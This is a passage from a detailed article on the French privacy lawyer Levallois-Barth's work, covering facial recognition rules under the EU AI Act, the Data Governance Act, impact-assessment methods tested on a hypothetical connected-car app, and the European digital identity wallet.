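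She worried more about the cumulative effect of surveillance technologies. People know there are cameras in the street, but not that somebody has since added facial or behavioural recognition to them. Each addition may pass a legal test without anyone considering the combined effect. She called the law's safeguards a legal response to "an essentially political problem".

### What the EU AI Act changed

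The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They add to the GDPR and the police directive, which remain in force. The Act follows distinctions similar to hers:

| Use | Levallois-Barth in 2020 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a claimed identity | Few legal problems | No ban, and not on the high-risk list |
| Live identification by police in public places | Useful at a specific time and place, but not as constant surveillance | A ban with narrow exceptions |
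| Building face databases from online photos | Named Clearview AI, which held 3 billion photos | A ban on untargeted collection |
| Reading emotions | Usually happens without the person's knowledge | A ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; elsewhere the operator must inform people |

Police may use live identification to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as kidnapping. They may also use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Shoplifting is not a listed crime, so the region-wide system that Levallois-Barth rejected is illegal.

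Her protest example is less certain, because whether possible weapons in a crowd amount to an imminent threat to life depends on what the police know. The Act also allows police to look only for specific people, which is a real limit because facial recognition can find a known suspect but can't identify which stranger has a gun.

The French upper house, the Sénat, took a harder line on this point in a report of May 2022. The report proposed banning live biometric surveillance in public, particularly at demonstrations, with very limited exceptions for the security forces. A Sénat committee later limited proposed experiments to exceptional cases with fixed times and places, which is close to Levallois-Barth's condition. The resulting bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à la reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public* (2024), reached the lower house's law committee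 in July 2024. Without a national law of this kind, French police cannot use the exceptions in the AI Act.

The Act does not ban police searches of recorded footage, but it classes them as high-risk. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not change the bans on facial recognition, which have been in force since February 2025.

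The law has done less about accumulation. In May 2023 France legalised experiments with software that analyses surveillance video for suspicious events, but excluded facial recognition. According to a later bill in the Assemblée nationale, getting people used to such software could lead to facial recognition. Levallois-Barth had described a very similar gradual shift in 2020.

In the interview she also noted how hard it is to control data once they leave Europe, especially after the EU's Court of Justice in 2020 struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement on transfers to the United States. A new agreement replaced it in 2023. The CNIL fined Clearview AI, for example, €20 million in October 2022, but a fine works poorly against a company with no European office.

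### Data governance: who has to earn trust?

Her last text from this period is about data sharing. In November 2020 the European Commission proposed the Data Governance Act, which would create a single European market for data. According to Mildebrath (2021) in *Data Governance Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, the case for acting is that organisations reuse too little data because they distrust sharing, have conflicting economic incentives and face technical obstacles.

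In response, the Commission proposed a class of neutral intermediaries. A company connecting data holders with data users could not use the data for its own purposes and would have to run the service through a separate legal entity. "Data altruism" organisations would collect data that people or companies give without seeking a reward, for purposes such as scientific research.

Levallois-Barth, Meseguer and the philosopher Mark Hunyadi criticised the proposal in I'MTech's *Data governance* in March 2021. The proposal used the word "trust" about fifteen times without defining it, a habit of lawmakers that Levallois-Barth had already noticed in her work on seals. They concluded that in practice "trust" meant the security of stored data and transactions, "nothing more, nothing less". In their view, the proposal assumed that people would share data because the market was safe, and nobody had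 asked whether a market was the right way to organise sharing.

They found support in the Commission's own impact assessment. The Commission had considered both compulsory certification for intermediaries and optional labels. It chose instead to make intermediaries notify an authority, which would check on them afterwards, and to let altruism organisations register if they wished. The three authors thought this guaranteed even less than an optional label.

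That is debatable. Unlike an optional label, notification binds every intermediary. But a label normally requires a company to be checked first, whereas under the Commission's plan an intermediary could start work before anyone had checked it. The earlier check is probably worth more to a person deciding whether to hand over data.

They also named alternatives that the Commission had passed over, including a European public data service, links between national public services, and public officials similar to notaries. They did not compare the costs or explain how these would work, so the list shows that the Commission had other choices, but not that any was better. They ended the article more gently than they began it, granting that the text contained "possible advances" and asking for citizens to have a say.

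The EU adopted the regulation in 2022, and it has applied since September 2023. The final version kept compulsory notification and optional registration, and still doesn't define trust. But it lets intermediaries ask the authority to confirm that they comply, and then use an EU label, which partly meets the authors' complaint. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the rules for intermediaries voluntary, which would take the law further from what the authors wanted.

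### The permanent committee

A decree of May 2024 created a permanent successor to the CNPEN, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique. President Emmanuel Macron appointed Kirchner to lead it, according to ActuIA's *Claude Kirchner takes the helm of the National Digital Ethics Advisory Committee*. Like the CNPEN, it is attached to the bioethics committee. It may choose its own subjects or answer questions from public authorities, and its members are unpaid (Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique, 2025).

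Levallois-Barth is not among the 20 people named in Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2025), which appoints 18 members and lists two more whom France's highest administrative and civil courts had already chosen. Only six of the CNPEN's 27 original members are on the list, so her absence was the usual outcome and is little evidence of her standing. Ministers and institutions also proposed most of the names. The CNIL's president proposed the computer scientist Fabien Tarissan, and the culture minister proposed Célia Zolynski, a law professor who had served with Levallois-Barth on the CNPEN.

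## Connected cars, digital identity and the move to IMT Atlantique, 2021–2026

While Levallois-Barth sat on the CNPEN, she worked on connected cars for Chaire C3S, which Télécom Paris had founded with Nokia, Renault, the parts maker Valeo and the consultancy Wavestone. She and Christophe Jouvray of Valeo directed the chair's legal research, which dealt with the impact assessments that Article 35 of the GDPR requires. In *Analyse d’Impact relative à la Protection des Données*, Levallois-Barth and Keller (2021) looked for the best method of assessing a car whose data pass through several companies.

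The researchers had little material to work with because companies treated their assessments as trade secrets and most legal articles only paraphrased the official guidelines. They therefore drew on interviews with six professionals, including consultants, researchers and data protection officers, held between December 2019 and June 2020. The interviews could identify problems, but six were too few to show how common those problems were. The researchers also used two assessments that public bodies had published and a survey by the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's institutions.

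### When an assessment is compulsory

Article 35 lists three cases that always count as high-risk and so need an assessment: automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

For other cases, the European authorities' guidelines list nine criteria: scoring people, automated decisions, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large-scale processing, combined datasets, vulnerable people, new technology, and processing that can deny someone a service or contract. The CNIL added biometric data, genetic data, location data and the monitoring of employees. Levallois-Barth and Keller treat an assessment as compulsory when processing meets any two of these thirteen criteria. The guidelines are slightly stricter, since one criterion is sometimes enough.

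The controller counts how many criteria its own project meets, which makes the rule easy to avoid. A consultant explained that a company could split one project into several smaller ones that each met only one criterion. A data protection officer said that his organisation assessed a product only when it was ready for industrial production, so field trials with real people's data had no legal framework. The European Data Protection Supervisor had found EU bodies playing down criteria in a similar way. A company that skips a compulsory assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover.

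### A car that recognises its passengers

To compare methods on a realistic case, Levallois-Barth and Keller worked with the chair's partners to invent Biomem, an app for a car's entertainment system. A camera recognises a passenger's face and logs that person in to a video subscription. If the driver switches on location tracking, the app also offers videos about places along the route, and advertisers bid to place advertisements in them.

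At registration, the app stores a template (a set of measurements of the face) in the car, and the template never leaves it. On each trip it takes a new picture, compares it with the template and deletes the picture. If the two match, the app sends the video company a certificate, and the company opens the account.

The responsible company depends on who offers the app:

- If an independent developer offers it, the developer is the controller for registration and location-based advertising, and the video company for access to its accounts. The carmaker only supplies technology and has to keep it secure.
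- If the carmaker offers it, the carmaker takes over the developer's duties.
- If the video company offers it, that company is the controller for everything.

Levallois-Barth and Keller argue that the face data fall under the GDPR's exemption for household activities, because the template stays under the user's exclusive control. That would leave the company with little more than security duties. This is debatable, since the driver switches the app on and the passenger whose face it scans may be a child. Levallois-Barth and Keller themselves point out that people in the back seat cannot see the warning icons on the dashboard. Their position on location data is stronger. They require consent because a driver's trips can reveal a home address, a place of worship or a sexual orientation.

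### Four methods, and none that suffices

The guidelines divide an assessment into four steps. The controller describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, analyses the risks, and decides how to reduce them. The guidelines do not prescribe a method, so Levallois-Barth and Keller tried four different methods on Biomem.

The CNIL's method is short and comes with free software. For each risk, the analyst considers three events (someone gains improper access to the data, alters them, or makes them disappear) and rates likelihood and severity on four levels. In one example, a Biomem employee passes a user's viewing preferences, which may hint at their politics or sexuality, to an advertising broker. Levallois-Barth and Keller rated the likelihood "significant" but the severity only "negligible" to "limited".

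Their main objection is that these three events come from computer security. If a company identifies a driver by combining two datasets that it may lawfully access, nobody has broken in, changed a record or deleted anything. They also found that the software handled multiple controllers poorly, and they had to export its questions to a spreadsheet and add pages.

PRIAM, which Sourya Joyee De and Daniel Le Métayer developed at the computing institute Inria in 2016, requires much more detail. The analyst lists every party, its motives and the weaknesses it could exploit, then builds a "harm tree" showing which events must happen before someone suffers. If a harm requires two independent events, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent events is enough, the probability of the harm is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

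If an employee has a 2% chance of leaking data and a buyer has a 20% chance of linking the data to a name, the probability of harm is 0.4%. A second, independent route to the harm with the same probability raises the total to about 0.8%. Both figures fall in PRIAM's middle band, from 0.1% to 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 2% and 20% are still the analyst's guesses.

The German method, from the federal information security office BSI, dates from 2011 and was designed for radio-frequency tags. It matches a fixed list of privacy goals to threats and then to remedies, which makes it simple to follow but hard to adapt. Analysts using it also score damage to the company's reputation and finances on the same three-level scale as harm to the individual.

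In the 2020 method from NIST, the US standards institute, severity means cost to the business. The analyst adds up four costs, each scored from 1 to 10, and multiplies the total by the likelihood. For a leak of Biomem registration data, the user's loss of dignity had a likelihood of 3 and costs of 2, 4, 3 and 4, giving a risk of 39. Loss of trust had a risk of 96. Levallois-Barth and Keller found this the easiest method to use, but it left out people's rights under the GDPR.

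They concluded that there was no "miracle methodology" and recommended combining several methods. PRIAM suits the description and the risk analysis because it follows data throughout their life cycle and shows what each company does with them. The CNIL's method suits the legal check and the choice of remedies because the CNIL will judge the result. BSI and NIST can add the company's own financial and reputational risks. For a fuller list of threats, they suggested LINDDUN, a privacy model from the Belgian university KU Leuven whose threats include the linking of separate records.

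This division of labour is sensible, but PRIAM takes a long time, and Le Métayer told them it was difficult to apply to a system already in use. Better methods also don't solve the scoring problem. Ireland's health service, for example, scored the risk that others would use its Covid app for new purposes at 20 out of 25, with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5. After accounting for planned safeguards, such as publishing the code and setting up an oversight committee, it lowered the likelihood to 2 and the impact to 1. Safeguards like these can make misuse less likely, but it is hard to see why they would make it so much less harmful.

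When several companies share data, a person should be able to exercise their rights through any of them, but interviewees had trouble getting even subcontractors to take part in an assessment. PRIAM includes harm to a group or to society, but Levallois-Barth and Keller left it out of their recommended version because nobody had a reliable way to measure it.

### Which harms should count?

In the last part of the study, on court decisions, Levallois-Barth and Keller found that French, British and American courts mostly compensated people for immediate moral damage, such as harm to their reputation, and rarely for what might happen after a leak. This led them to the much narrower conclusion that an assessment should concentrate on immediate risks: computer security, informing people, and letting them exercise their rights.

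This fits poorly with their criticism of the CNIL's method for leaning too heavily on security. It also confuses the task of a court, which decides whether to compensate someone for harm already done, with that of an impact assessment, which is supposed to prevent harm, including kinds that victims would struggle to prove. The law has also changed since, as the two authors had foreseen. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that fear of future misuse of leaked data can itself count as damage.

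In a talk on 31 March 2022, *Informations personnelles et cybersécurité*, Levallois-Barth (2022) described how the payment company Slimpay had left a server open to the internet from November 2015 to February 2020. The server held data, including bank details, on more than 12 million people. The CNIL considered the risk high because of possible phishing and identity theft, and Levallois-Barth stressed that the absence of proven harm did not excuse the security failure.

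In the same talk she revised the recommended combination:

| Step | 2021 study | March 2022 talk |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the processing | PRIAM | CNIL if simple, PRIAM if several parties share data |
| Check necessity and proportionality | CNIL | CNIL |
| Analyse the risks | PRIAM, with BSI and NIST for the company's own losses, and LINDDUN | Security standards and the French EBIOS method, then PRIAM, with BSI and NIST for the company's own losses |
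| Choose remedies | CNIL | CNIL |

The new first step is more practical, since a small firm with one customer file hardly needs PRIAM. The third step moves closer to the security approach that the study had criticised, because the CNIL had borrowed much of its vocabulary from EBIOS. She ended with two open questions: how to assess processing that involves several parties, and how to assess very large-scale systems. Her example, the European digital identity wallet, raises both.

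### How the wallet works

The European Commission proposed the digital identity wallet in June 2021 as part of a revision of the eIDAS regulation, which the EU adopted in 2024. According to a European Parliament summary, every member state must make a wallet available to its people and companies. It will usually be a phone app and will work online and offline.

Renting a car shows the main steps in using the wallet. A state first confirms who the user is and puts official identity data in the wallet. Other approved bodies add documents such as a driving licence. The rental company, which must be on a public register, asks for the details it needs. The user agrees to share them, and the company checks electronically that they are genuine. The user can also sign the contract in the wallet with a qualified electronic signature.

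*European digital identity wallets*, a 2026 article by Laurent and Levallois-Barth for The Conversation, explains the protections for users. A compulsory dashboard shows what data the wallet has sent and lets people report suspicious requests to their data protection authority. The wallet should also use "zero-knowledge proofs", a mathematical technique for proving a single fact, such as a minimum age. The chair's 2016 handbook had recommended this technique, which the law encourages but does not require.

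Users can also choose pseudonyms, which a business may refuse only if the law requires it to know who the customer is. This largely resolves the complaint about eIDAS that Levallois-Barth and Chauvet made in 2016.

In her 2022 talk, Levallois-Barth described a "double certification" of the digital identity wallet, one for cybersecurity and one for compliance with the GDPR. The Commission's proposal made both compulsory, but the final regulation requires only the cybersecurity certificate and makes the GDPR one optional. The GDPR still applies to every wallet, but a state can release one without an outside certifier confirming that it complies.

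Even two certificates would not solve the problem of having several parties involved. A wallet connects the app's provider, the state, the bodies that issue documents and every business that requests them. Each could pass its own impact assessment while nobody examined what their combined records reveal. Levallois-Barth continued to work on this network with the computer scientist Maryline Laurent. *Les acteurs de l’écosystème technique relatifs aux identités numériques*, their paper of January 2024, covered the suppliers of attributes, certificates, electronic signatures and wallets (Levallois-Barth and Laurent, 2024).

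### The roll-out and its risks

As of early December 2026, each member state has until the end of the month to issue at least one certified wallet, and existing national apps such as France Identité and Poland's mObywatel have to meet the new rules. Banks and other businesses that need strong customer authentication must accept the wallet by the end of 2027. The Commission wants 80% of the population to have one by 2030.

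Testing will continue after the wallets are due. The European Commission's *PILOT PROJECTS* page lists six large trials. Four have ended, and two that began in 2025, including APTITUDE, are still active. APTITUDE covers border checks, hotel and transport check-ins, vehicle documents, and payments, according to *The APTITUDE project*, a page from Estonia's information system authority (RIA). It runs until 30 September 2027, according to *APTITUDE*, a page from its Greek partner GRNET. The first official wallets will therefore probably offer less than the border crossings and paperless car rentals their supporters describe.

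Levallois-Barth has followed the European digital identity wallet with both interest and suspicion. In April 2022, she contributed to a Belgian newspaper column that asked why Europe was rushing to introduce it. In a second column, *Le wallet, ou portefeuille européen d'identité numérique*, Hunyadi, Levallois-Barth and colleagues (2023) argued that the wallet was more than a technical object and asked whether it was leading to a "market-conforming" democracy. But in a December 2023 article on banking, *Marché de la confiance et identité numérique sur les services bancaires*, Levallois-Barth (2023) wrote that the pandemic had shown how useful a reliable online identity would be.

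Levallois-Barth's 2026 article with Laurent is closer to this second view. They think the wallet could become "an extremely useful everyday tool", help fight fraud and give people more control over their data. They worry most that people will have to use it, which would exclude those who cannot afford or operate the technology. The regulation makes the wallet voluntary and forbids services from disadvantaging people who don't use it. However, the alternative can be another digital login, so Laurent and Levallois-Barth want paper documents to remain available. Paper would also help a state keep working during a cyberattack.

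They also warn that verified names and diplomas will be especially valuable to thieves, and that certification cannot guarantee safety. They cite the 2021 Pegasus spyware affair, in which attackers took over phones. A certificate for one app gives limited protection if someone controls the whole phone.

Their last concern is foreign control of wallets supplied by private companies from outside Europe. They mention Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under US sanctions since August 2025. If such a company had to obey its own government, a European could lose access to their digital identity. Laurent and Levallois-Barth want effective oversight and penalties that deter companies, but they do not say who should impose them. They also note that decisions on enrolment, revocation and cybersecurity had still not been made, even though the system was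 due the same year.

### Nantes and the chair today

Levallois-Barth moved from Télécom Paris to IMT Atlantique between November 2021, when the connected-car study still listed her at Télécom Paris, and December 2023, when her banking article listed her at IMT Atlantique. Her rank is less clear. The chair's undated team page calls her "Associate Professor", while the 2026 article calls her *professeur en droit*, or professor of law. A loose translation probably explains the title on the CNPEN's English page, but it cannot explain the 2026 article's wording, which is in French. She may have been promoted after the team page was written, but an author's byline is weak evidence of academic rank.

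By the end of 2023 she also held a second chair, on the economics of data commons (data that a group shares and manages together), and sat on the data and AI ethics committee of Orange, one of the VP-IP chair's sponsors.

The VP-IP chair has moved too. A brochure of April 2025 from Chaire VP-IP describes it as an IMT chair run by IMT Atlantique, although Laurent and the economist Patrick Waelbroeck remain at other IMT schools. The five research themes of 2013, which Levallois-Barth still presented in March 2022, have become four:

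- digital identities, centred on the European wallet for individuals, companies and public bodies
- "privacy as a business model", including the effects of the GDPR and its influence abroad
- data sovereignty, covering data from people, companies, states and connected objects
- "intelligences and the world of data", which covers AI and data regulation

Identity is the only theme that remains almost unchanged. The internet of things no longer has its own heading, and the chair now studies data of every kind. "Privacy as a business model" is essentially the founders' old argument that respecting privacy can be profitable.

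On AI, the chair mainly tells companies that they will have to comply with new EU rules. Chaire VP-IP's *Newsletter N°26* (2025) covered the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and the criticism it drew from industry and campaign groups. Neither the brochure nor the newsletter has a named author, so they are evidence of the chair's interests but not of Levallois-Barth's own position on AI.

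The chair's current corporate sponsors are IN Groupe, Orange and Clever Cloud, a European cloud company. The CNIL remains a partner, but BNP Paribas, a founding sponsor, is no longer listed as one. When Institut Mines-Télécom announced Clever Cloud's arrival, Levallois-Barth welcomed its commitment to "digital sovereignty, including data sovereignty". According to the brochure, corporate sponsors get a say in choosing case studies, privileged access to results and a tax reduction worth 60% of their support, so the old question of the chair's independence from its sponsors remains.

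IMT Atlantique's own work on the wallet is growing. The school advertised a twelve-month post in Nantes from April 2026, *Postdoc in research in digital law, cybersecurity/privacy protection*, to study the legal and ethical requirements for wallets as part of APTITUDE. The subject and campus match Levallois-Barth's, but the advertisement names only the school's social sciences department, so it is unclear whether the researcher will belong to her team.
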